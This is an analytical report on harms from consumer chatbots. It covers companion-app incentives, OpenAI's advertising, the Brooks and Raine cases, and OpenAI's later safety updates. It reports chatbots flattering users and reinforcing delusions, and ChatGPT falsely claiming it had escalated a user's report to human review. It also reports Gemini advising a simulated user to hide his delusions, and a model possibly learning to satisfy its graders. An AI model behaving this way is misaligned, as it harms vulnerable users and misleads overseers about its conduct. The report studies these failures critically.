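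These effects are small, since the best line added less than a minute and a half. These lines can also work only on people who say goodbye. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of real conversations from Flourish and 23.2% of those from the older chatbot Cleverbot, though the share was above half in the longest ones. An extra 80 seconds harms almost nobody. It matters more that a few words can change usage this much without giving the user anything, because companies choose among versions by comparing usage.

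### How Claude's users rated the worst conversations

Both experiments used invented chatbots or staged conversations. Anthropic's January 2026 study examined real conversations for disempowerment, meaning the potential to distort what a user believes, values or does. Riskier conversations had high thumbs-up rates, and the study also shows which kinds of harm such ratings would miss.

Sharma and colleagues searched more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for signs that users had actually been harmed. Some users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted for them, often to a partner or relative, and their conversations got fewer thumbs-ups than average. Others had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy against them, and seemed to have acted on it, but they still rated their conversations favorably.

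The method partly explains this pattern, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to leave a good rating. The result for false beliefs is still troubling, because a company that learned from these ratings would see a low rating from a user who regrets sending a text message but a high one from a user who falsely believes his neighbors are spying on him.

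People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample may not represent Claude's users in general. No one knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, either. But the topic of conversation doesn't fully explain the high ratings, since the researchers found a consistent pattern across topics.

Anthropic also tested whether its own training would reward such replies. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request for a moral verdict on someone else, and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. They then used a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. Stronger selection with this model didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. So a developer can keep users' short-term preferences from making its chatbot much worse on this measure, at least on artificial prompts.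 But the usual training target didn't make Claude much better either, so a developer has to decide to work on the problem separately.

Making ChatGPT safer may be becoming a greater commercial risk for OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer ChatGPT, and that requests for advice have overtaken requests for writing. Much of that advice will be about everyday matters, such as which laptop to buy or what to cook. Still, a company has more to lose from making its chatbot less pleasant when people increasingly use it outside work.

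### What different business models reward

A developer's incentives depend on who pays and for what. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of conversation costs a company 25 cents in computing. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and chats for 10 hours brings in $17.50 after that cost. A subscriber who chats for 120 hours, or four hours a day, costs $30, so the company loses $10. A flat subscription therefore gives a company a reason to discourage very heavy use, as a safety team would also want.

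A subscription model gives a chatbot company much less reason to discourage emotional reliance than to discourage marathon sessions, which can lose money because they use so much computing. The company makes its money from people who don't cancel, so someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every night because she has stopped calling her friends is an ideal customer. If computing gets cheaper, marathon sessions also stop losing money.

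Advertising can remove a company's financial reason to want its heaviest users to log off. If an hour of conversation cost 25 cents in computing and earned 40 cents from ads, the company would make 15 cents. Someone who chats for 120 hours a month would then bring in $18, and someone who chats for 10 hours would bring in $1.50. Longer use is profitable only if the ads earn more than the computing costs, and advertisers may pay far more for a conversation about buying a car than for one about metaphysics.

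Most companion apps combine these incentives. De Freitas and colleagues note that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads and that every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Users' attachment helps sell both the ads and the extras. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users responded with something like grief, so a company that makes its characters less intimate risks losing its most devoted customers.

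Business customers create a different incentive. A firm that buys a chatbot to write software or answer customers wants correct output, and praise for a broken program costs it money, so selling to firms should reward accuracy over flattery. But this does little directly for distressed users, because the firm's purchasing manager never sees the conversations a distressed employee has with a chatbot. A developer with mostly business customers has less to lose by making its consumer chatbot safer, but it also has fewer customers who will complain if it doesn't.

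OpenAI has all of these sources of income except companion apps. It describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and fees from software developers. Its ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. That is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, though many of them see no ads.

ChatGPT had no advertising in 2025, so ads can't explain OpenAI's conduct that year. Most users paid nothing and cost money to serve, yet managers already closely tracked the share of users who came back each day and week. A startup that depends on investors has reasons to want growth long before each user is profitable.

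### Hitzig's warning about advertising

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for Americans on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan (Fortune, 2026). Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began in February. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

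Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be a critical source of revenue, as quoted by Futurism. But she worried that advertising built on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her calling these disclosures "an archive of human candor that has no precedent".

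Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* summarizes her comparison with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a say in its policies but weakened those commitments as advertising revenue grew. On this view, OpenAI's present intentions matter less than the pressure it will face once much of its income depends on ads.

OpenAI's answer is partly that ads help keep a free version available to people who can't afford a subscription. In its advertising principles, it also promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers won't see users' conversations, and that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps the last promise, much of the danger in the arithmetic above goes away.

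The principles allow much of what Hitzig feared. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described a system in which a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI can keep the conversations private from advertisers under this system because its own software reads them. But the company now earns money by inferring people's wants from what they confide, and someone who is manic or desperate may reveal wants that an advertiser could profitably exploit.

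Hitzig's argument is a forecast, and none of this shows that ads have made ChatGPT more flattering or harder to leave. Outsiders also can't easily check a promise not to optimize for time spent. A company could keep that promise and still choose the versions that bring users back, so OpenAI could make its promise more credible by publishing how much weight it gives retention when choosing between versions.

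### What a fix might cost

Suppose a safety fix would make 0.5% of ChatGPT's users leave. With 800 million users, that is 4 million people, and if each brings in $10 a year, the fix costs $40 million a year. Both the 0.5% and the $10 are invented. The company would set that against the legal and reputational costs it expects to avoid:

the fix pays if (reduction in yearly chance of a scandal) × (cost of the scandal) > $40 million

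If a scandal would cost $1 billion in damages, legal fees and lost customers, the fix pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of one by more than 4 percentage points. For a scandal costing $200 million, it would have to cut that chance by more than 20 points. A developer with a fairly modest fear of lawsuits would have a financial reason to make the fix in the first case but probably not in the second.

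However, executives at a fast-growing company may judge what users are worth by the company's valuation rather than by this year's revenue. When investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, that came to $625 for each of its 800 million weekly users. At that price, losing 4 million users costs $2.5 billion, so the fix isn't worth it even if it is certain to prevent a $1 billion scandal. This calculation is crude because the valuation also covered OpenAI's other products, and users who leave over a safety fix may be worth less than average. But it helps explain why a change that looks cheap relative to this year's revenue can alarm people responsible for growth.

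Losing users could also save the company money, because some of those who leave might be free users whose long conversations cost more than they bring in.

Whichever figure executives use, they are leaving out most of the benefit. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a $40 million fix would be worthwhile for society if it prevented four deaths a year. The company pays for the whole fix but benefits only to the extent that those deaths would have led to lawsuits, bad publicity or lost subscriptions. It could therefore calculate its own costs and benefits correctly, reject the fix, and leave everyone else worse off.

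### Whether users would really leave

Defenders of the companies can reply that hurting customers is bad for business. A parent who reads about a teenager's death may delete the app, and a school or employer may ban it. Companies also face a backlash when their chatbots annoy people enough. Participants in the companion experiments disliked the most blatant manipulation, and one participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and compared it to an abusive former partner.

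But public anger works best against harm that people can see. Users quickly noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update, whereas Cheng's participants thought their flattering chatbot was fair. Bad publicity also comes late, because a family may need months to find the chat log and longer to decide whether to talk about it, while a company can get retention test results within weeks.

ChatGPT's growth is a better reason to doubt that safer chatbots lose many users or much revenue. By October 2025, OpenAI had released a model that pushed back more against delusions. Over the next year, ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The extra safeguards clearly didn't ruin the product. But if a fix had driven away 0.5% of users, the loss of 4 million would be hard to see in a total that grew by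 400 million. OpenAI's managers also raised concerns about the safer chatbot's appeal in an internal "Code Orange" memo in October 2025.

The companies could measure the effect on retention more directly by withholding a seemingly harmless fix, such as firmer disagreement with false beliefs, from a small group of users and comparing how many users stay with and without it after six months or a year. Nobody outside the companies has this kind of data, so claims that safety loses users or builds loyalty are based largely on short experiments and guesswork.

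Measuring over a longer period would also change which version of a chatbot a company selects. Users might tire of empty praise or regret the advice they took, so a version that seemed less charming in the first week could do better overall. Emotional reliance would be harder to select against, because people who have drifted away from their friends and come to depend on a chatbot are especially likely to still be using it a year later.

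## What developers knew, and when

When a developer knew about a harm partly determines whether difficulty, poor measurement, short staffing or fear of losing users excuses a delay in fixing it. But "the company knew" can mean that an employee predicted a product would cause a certain kind of harm, that staff learned the harm was happening to real users, or that the company held a signal about one particular user, such as a complaint or a message its software had flagged.

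Each kind of knowledge calls for a different response. Developers who predict a harm have reason to test for it before launch and watch for it afterwards. Once staff learn that a product is hurting people, they have reason to find out how many and to drop less urgent work. A signal about one user is a reason to help that user, if somebody sees it in time. OpenAI's staff predicted some of the harms two years before ChatGPT existed, and its executives had heard from users with strange beliefs by March 2025. Outsiders know much less about who at the company saw signals about particular users.

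### What OpenAI's staff predicted

In 2020 OpenAI let other companies build products on its language model, and one of those products was the companion app Replika. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, said that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

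Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, was alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting a model that nobody had trained to give therapy. When she asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companion apps in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let one of them, Replika, use OpenAI's technology, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

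Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her evidence supports this well for dangerous answers to people at risk, which the model gave in her own tests, and for emotional reliance, which was seen in Replika's users. Little of that evidence concerned delusion.

OpenAI did respond to the debate, losing a customer and changing its rules. But the new rule limited what other companies could sell and didn't improve how OpenAI's own models answered a suicidal person. A defender could argue that Krueger's results were a poor guide to ChatGPT, because she tested an older model with much less training in how to behave than ChatGPT later received. Her results were still a good reason to repeat the tests on each new model, in the kinds of conversation people have with it.

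The warning about sycophancy was more abstract. In 2021 a researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" that would "single-mindedly pursue human approval". That description doesn't obviously suggest a case like that of a man in Toronto who thinks his mathematics could break the internet. But developers could test for the behavior it described, as Anthropic showed when it built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

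### What Bing showed about long conversations

In early 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. This set off another discussion inside OpenAI, about how misbehaving models might manipulate people. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and temporarily limited their length.

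A company that had invested billions in OpenAI had publicly discovered that OpenAI's technology behaved worse in long conversations, and had found a crude remedy it could apply immediately. OpenAI acknowledged about two and a half years later that its own safeguards could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

OpenAI has been vague about when it discovered this. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, a spokesperson said that "we've learned over time" that the safeguards can become less reliable, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyers think the design of the company's tests hid the problem. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, cites figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On questions about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations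 with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before releasing it.

That is the plaintiffs' inference, and it is hard to reconcile with another claim in their complaint, that OpenAI knew about the flaw and concealed it. A company that tested only single prompts might not have known how much worse its model did in a conversation, though after the problems with Bing's chatbot it had good reason to check.

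The next warning came from ChatGPT's voice mode, which sounded so flirtatious during its May 2024 demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Some of the outside testers OpenAI had brought in to look for faults told the voice they would miss it. If they could grow fond of it in a short trial, lonely customers could presumably grow much fonder over several months. OpenAI responded by starting its study with MIT.

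### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar" and said the company hadn't seen this behavior before.

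Kwon and Krueger can both be right. People at OpenAI had foreseen that users might become attached to a chatbot, or that it might give a suicidal person a terrible answer. Fewer seem to have expected it to persuade people that they had made cosmic discoveries. The people who sent the emails were also thrilled, so a less attentive executive might have read them as praise.

From March, OpenAI's leaders could no longer say they were unaware of any problem, though they could fairly say they didn't know how many users were affected or whether anyone had been hurt. That same month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents, and that he had suffered a "delusional breakdown". *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening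 delusions and paranoia. These complaints show that families had noticed the problem, but they went to a regulator, so they don't show what OpenAI knew.

OpenAI released its most sycophantic update about a month after the emails arrived. It is unclear whether the people who approved it had seen the emails.

### What Adler found in the Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks's delusion began in May 2025, about two months after executives learned of similar cases. His conversations with the chatbot ran to more than a million words. Adler, who had left OpenAI some months before the delusion began, contacted Brooks and, with his permission, analyzed the conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

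In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT publicly released a set of classifiers they had developed to study users' emotional well-being. Each one labels messages for a single quality, such as whether the chatbot validates the user's feelings. Adler ran some of them on parts of the transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

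Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI's classifiers could detect this behavior but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Running a classifier in the autumn can show that it would have flagged a conversation in the spring, but not that OpenAI ran it then or that anyone looked at the result. OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the tools on its product. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* quotes Adler's conditional claim that "the concerning signs were there" if someone at OpenAI had been using the tools. Adler no longer worked at the company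 when Brooks was using ChatGPT, so he couldn't have seen for himself what its staff were monitoring.

The percentages also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. ChatGPT was flattering many people that spring. A score of 85% for unwavering agreement would have made Brooks easy to find if the usual rate was 20%, but not if it was 80%. OpenAI could provide the comparison by running the same classifiers on a random sample of conversations from May 2025 and publishing the rates.

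The amount of time Brooks spent on ChatGPT was a simpler sign. Nolan puts the conversation at 300 hours and Zeff the episode at 21 days, which comes to about 14 hours a day. Some people who leave ChatGPT open that long are writing software, but ChatGPT tells very few of them in nearly every reply that they are special. Searching for users with both signs would have given OpenAI a much shorter list than searching for either one alone.

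### How OpenAI answered Brooks

Brooks also told OpenAI what had happened to him. His report is stronger evidence than the classifiers because it doesn't depend on guessing which tools the company was running.

He first tried to report the problem through the chatbot. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, and later that the conversation was marked for human review as "a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. ChatGPT had no way to send anything to OpenAI's staff and couldn't see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. ChatGPT made these claims so insistently that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added a reporting feature, which it had not.

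False assurances like these can stop a company from learning about harm, because a user who believes them has no reason to write to anyone else. Adler mentions another user, who died in a confrontation with police that April and had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. The same confusion can arise with other chatbots. *AI Psychosis*, the Observer's investigation, describes a British sign-maker named Jim who told xAI's chatbot Grok what had happened after doctors detained him in a psychiatric facility. Grok listed options, including an appeal against his detention. When he opened a new chat and asked it nonsensical questions, it engaged with them enthusiastically. There is no sign that anyone at xAI learned of his crisis from these chats.

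Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team. He said the experience "had a severe psychological impact on me" and that others might be harmed before they could step away. He described how ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to contact government agencies, and he offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, the support team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

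Brooks wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked support to pass it to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still got no reply that addressed his report.

Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and many of whom aren't equipped to deal with a person in crisis. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wrote in each week, the team would receive 80,000 messages. But most of those would be about passwords and payments, and a simple search for phrases such as "psychological harm" would have found Brooks's second email. Executives had known for about two months that something strange was happening to some users. Either nobody had told the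 support team to look out for such users, or the instruction hadn't worked.

OpenAI had received a clear report about Brooks, but quite possibly nobody with the power to change ChatGPT ever read it. Failing to get a report to the people who can act on it is different from ignoring a warning, and a company can fix it without any advance in AI.

### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Raine's parents make the more serious allegation that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected that their son was in danger and the company did nothing. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded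 that he was 16, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

No court has tested these claims. The complaint says OpenAI's systems recorded the scores at the time, but OpenAI also offers its moderation model to outside developers, so lawyers who had the chat logs could in principle have produced the scores themselves. If they did, the scores would have the same weakness as Adler's, because they would show what OpenAI could have detected rather than what it did detect. OpenAI's records could show whether its systems produced the scores at the time.

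If the figures are right, false alarms are a poor excuse for inaction. Nelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model wrongly flagged about one message in 1,000. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages in a week would get one flag on average, and would almost never get 20 by chance. False alarms do cluster; for example, a novelist writing about suicide will trigger the model repeatedly. Still, listing only users with many flags over several weeks would produce a far shorter and more accurate list than listing everyone with a single flagged message.

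The complaint also contains a detail that helps OpenAI. The last photograph Raine sent, which showed what he was about to use, received a self-harm score of 0%. A system that relied on catching the most dangerous moment would have missed it. Only the pattern over the earlier months could have revealed the danger in time.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it, and that a full reading of the chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, and said that the family had quoted parts of the chats that "require more context" (*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*).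 It filed the fuller chats under seal, so outsiders can't judge how much the missing context matters.

Most of this concerns what caused his death, but the figure of 100 may help the family show what OpenAI knew. If the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, and OpenAI could hardly say that its software failed to detect them. It is unclear whether those signs were ever reported outside the chat.

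Raine's messages probably didn't reach a human reviewer. The review procedure that OpenAI described in August 2025 covered threats to harm other people, not self-harm. The Pulitzer Center reports that some employees have read disturbing conversations from individual users, so a few of them must have known about somebody's crisis, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about Raine's.

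TIME (2025) reports that the Raine family's amended complaint changed its theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, and that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They may try to do so with evidence of what the company knew in general, such as its warnings about long conversations, even if no employee read Raine's messages.

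### How the dates differ by harm

The public evidence gives OpenAI a different history for each harm.

| Harm | Earliest prediction or test | Staff knew it was happening | Signal about a particular user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled suicidal intent | 2020, in Krueger's tests | By August 2025 at the latest | From December 2024, if the Raine family's figures are right |
| Emotional reliance | 2020, in the Replika debate | 2020 among Replika's users; 2024 among testers of ChatGPT's voice mode | No clear example |
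| Reinforced delusion | 2021, as a general warning about sycophancy | March 2025, from emails to executives | About May 2025, in Brooks's messages to support |

These are the dates that outsiders can establish. Developers could have known earlier, because companies choose which findings to release. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that they are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

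OpenAI's record looks best on delusion. It released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusional beliefs, about five months after the emails. That isn't a long time to train and test a new model, though OpenAI could have warned its support staff much sooner. Its record looks worst on suicide, because an employee had seen the technology give dangerous answers nearly five years before Raine died.

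### What other developers knew

For other companies, the public evidence mostly shows the latest date by which they must have known. A company learns of an alleged harm when it is sued, even if nobody there had noticed it before. Character.AI had faced at least two such lawsuits by August 2025. One concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old, and another alleged that its chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to kill his parents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company has since settled several families' cases, so no court will decide what its employees knew in those cases.

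Google was notified of alleged psychological harm from Gemini by February 2026, when the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued the company. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and coached him through suicide. Google has expressed sympathy for affected families and says it develops its safeguards with mental health professionals.

Some people at Google understood the general problem in detail. In Nature Mental Health, Dohnány et al., who include staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, describe a feedback loop between a chatbot's habits and a user's biases that can reinforce false beliefs and deepen isolation. They also simulated the loop. The paper shows that Google had expertise on the problem, but it doesn't show what the company's leaders knew, because researchers who publish a paper haven't necessarily briefed the managers who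 run Gemini.

Investigators accused Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 of misleading children with AI mental health tools "disguised as therapy", eWeek reports. Their suspicions don't establish what Meta's staff knew by then. Evidence of that would have to come from the company's internal documents or from people who worked there.

Unlike OpenAI in March 2025, all these companies could learn about the problem from news reports about OpenAI. The flattery of its April update was international news, and by late August so was the Raine lawsuit. Yet when the doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls tested chatbots in early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro told a simulated user to hide his delusions from his family and his psychiatrist. Google said it couldn't fully assess the result because it hadn't seen the conversations. It has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the new model appears to be safer.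 A developer whose chatbot behaved like that in 2026 can't easily argue that nobody foresaw the problem.

### How much of this is hindsight

Warnings look clearer once they have come true. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's researchers worried about many possible harms, some of which largely failed to materialize. Reporters who investigate a disaster look for the people who predicted it, and few will interview an employee who predicted one that never happened. Krueger's remark that the harm was "foreseen" appeared five years after the debate, though the memos and Slack messages should show what people argued at the time.

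The evidence was also more mixed in those years than it looks today. In one survey, 3% of student Replika users reported that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Commenters on the LessWrong post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* point out that the survey data came from late 2021. The results appeared in 2024, so nobody at OpenAI could have read them at the time. But a manager could reasonably have argued in 2021 that companion chatbots might save some lives as well as endanger others.

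This is a good defense against the charge that OpenAI should have halted or redesigned its products because of a prediction. Suppose its staff raise 50 worrying possibilities a year and five turn out to be real. A company that rebuilt its product for each one would never release anything. But testing a prediction is much cheaper than rebuilding a product. If a warning has a one in ten chance of being right and a test costs $100,000, the test is worth running whenever it could avert more than $1 million of harm. A single wrongful death would exceed that by most estimates. Krueger had also already shown that one person could do a basic version of the test by typing in some questions.

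The warnings from Replika's users, the Bing episode and the voice testers all involved people talking to a chatbot as if it were a person. The harms differed, so the warnings didn't predict what happened to Brooks. But they gave OpenAI repeated reasons to study long, personal conversations, which it began to do only in the autumn of 2024.

In his complaint to OpenAI, Brooks described the harm in plain words, offered proof and asked for the right department. To handle it properly, the company needed someone to read his email and know where to send it, so it cannot defend its response by saying the harm was clear only in hindsight.

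## What happened to the harms once developers acted

OpenAI mishandled Allan Brooks's report, but within months it had retrained ChatGPT's default model and announced large improvements. When a harm shrinks quickly once a company works on it, the company could probably have reduced it sooner, whereas a harm that survives several rounds of serious work is more plausibly hard to remove. ChatGPT's replies to people in obvious distress got better within weeks. Progress has been slower on dangers that build up over long conversations, and some of OpenAI's protections for teenagers failed in ways that have little to do with hard research problems.

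### OpenAI's October 2025 results

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, while OpenAI was still working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. On October 3 the company released an updated version. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the update, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers.

To measure the update's effect, OpenAI used language models to grade the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of harm. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the October version with the older GPT-4o. Finally, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT broke the company's guidelines in real conversations before and after the update.

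| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies in the automated test, August to October | Fall in bad replies, automated test | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | Fall in bad replies, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | About 80% |

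The third column follows from the second. All the figures are OpenAI's own, including those based on clinicians' ratings.

The clinicians' ratings show the smallest improvement in every row. This is odd because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI and outside testers consider less safe than the August version of GPT-5, and a less safe baseline should make the improvement look bigger. By the clinicians' ratings, about three-fifths of the bad replies to psychotic or delusional users remained.

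One likely reason is how OpenAI built the automated tests. OpenAI's safety report *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests were built around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random tenth of a large set of conversations. If a developer tests them only on the conversations that the old model failed, the old model will score close to zero and the new one about 90%, even though it is no safer. This effect would be strongest in the tests of delusion and emotional reliance, which OpenAI created after releasing the August version and which showed the largest gains.

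The model may also have learned to satisfy the graders. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their behavior, so a model could get better at following the guides without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

Neither problem accounts for the whole improvement. The clinicians also saw a substantial improvement, and the estimates from real conversations don't depend on a set of old failures. Even the smallest of those estimates, a 65% fall, is large for an update released seven weeks after the version OpenAI compared it with.

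The update also had few measured side effects. Scores rose on 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI tested and fell by less than a percentage point on the other, extremism. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. These tests don't measure whether people enjoyed talking to the new version, and some users had already complained that GPT-5 was cold. But the August and October versions were about equally capable, so the difference between them is a good guide to what safety training could achieve. That difference is evidence that technical difficulty was not the main reason ChatGPT gave so many bad replies to people in crisis.

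OpenAI had no release tests for delusion or emotional reliance when it launched the August version, and the model improved soon after the company built them. This fits the measurement explanation better, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI hadn't built the tests earlier.

### Whether the gains lasted

Less than six weeks after the October update, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1, whose Instant version it called more conversational. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), this version did slightly worse than the October model on the tests of mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August one.

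By then OpenAI was also estimating how often new versions gave bad replies during A/B tests, which it had not done for the sycophantic update of April 2025. In these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better than the October model on mental health, slightly worse on emotional reliance and about the same on suicide. OpenAI had low confidence in all three results because bad replies were rare and its A/B tests were relatively small.

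GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it replies, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult test of emotional reliance but better with real users, and OpenAI was highly confident in the second finding. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, which the new model has to recover from. Most real conversations don't start that way, so a small change in score on this kind of test is a poor guide to whether users are getting better replies.

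By April 2026 OpenAI's models were scoring so well on some older tests that the company needed harder ones. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which simulated users respond to what the chatbot says, so a conversation can go wrong in unscripted ways. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the new model's results on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

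OpenAI scores these conversations by the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies. Even with a high score, a long conversation can be likely to contain a violation. If 99% of messages complied and failures were independent, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

The newest results show further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intent. It also reports gains over the previous model in all six areas of its tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

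These reports are hard to combine into a single trend because OpenAI changes its tests, graders and policies over time. It warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Each card can show that a model scored better than its predecessor on that month's test, but outsiders cannot work out how much safer ChatGPT became between August 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI could fix this by running every new model on a fixed, secret set of a few hundred test conversations.

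### Carrying warning signs forward

Long conversations had been a problem for chatbots since Bing's in 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It published a chart for one especially difficult type of conversation, in which the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm.

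The danger is fairly plain when a user asks for instructions, but sometimes it emerges only over several messages or chats. In May 2026 OpenAI described changes meant for those cases. It retrained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs in the same conversation, and introduced safety summaries to carry those signs between conversations.

A safety summary is a short factual note about something worrying that a user said earlier. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes the note. OpenAI keeps it for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then withhold a detail it would otherwise have given, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative. Forensic psychologists and suicide prevention specialists advised on when to create a note and how long it should remain relevant.

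In OpenAI's internal tests, safe replies to suicide and self-harm cases increased by 50% in long single conversations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For threats to other people, safe replies increased by 16% in the single-conversation tests and 52% in the multi-conversation tests.

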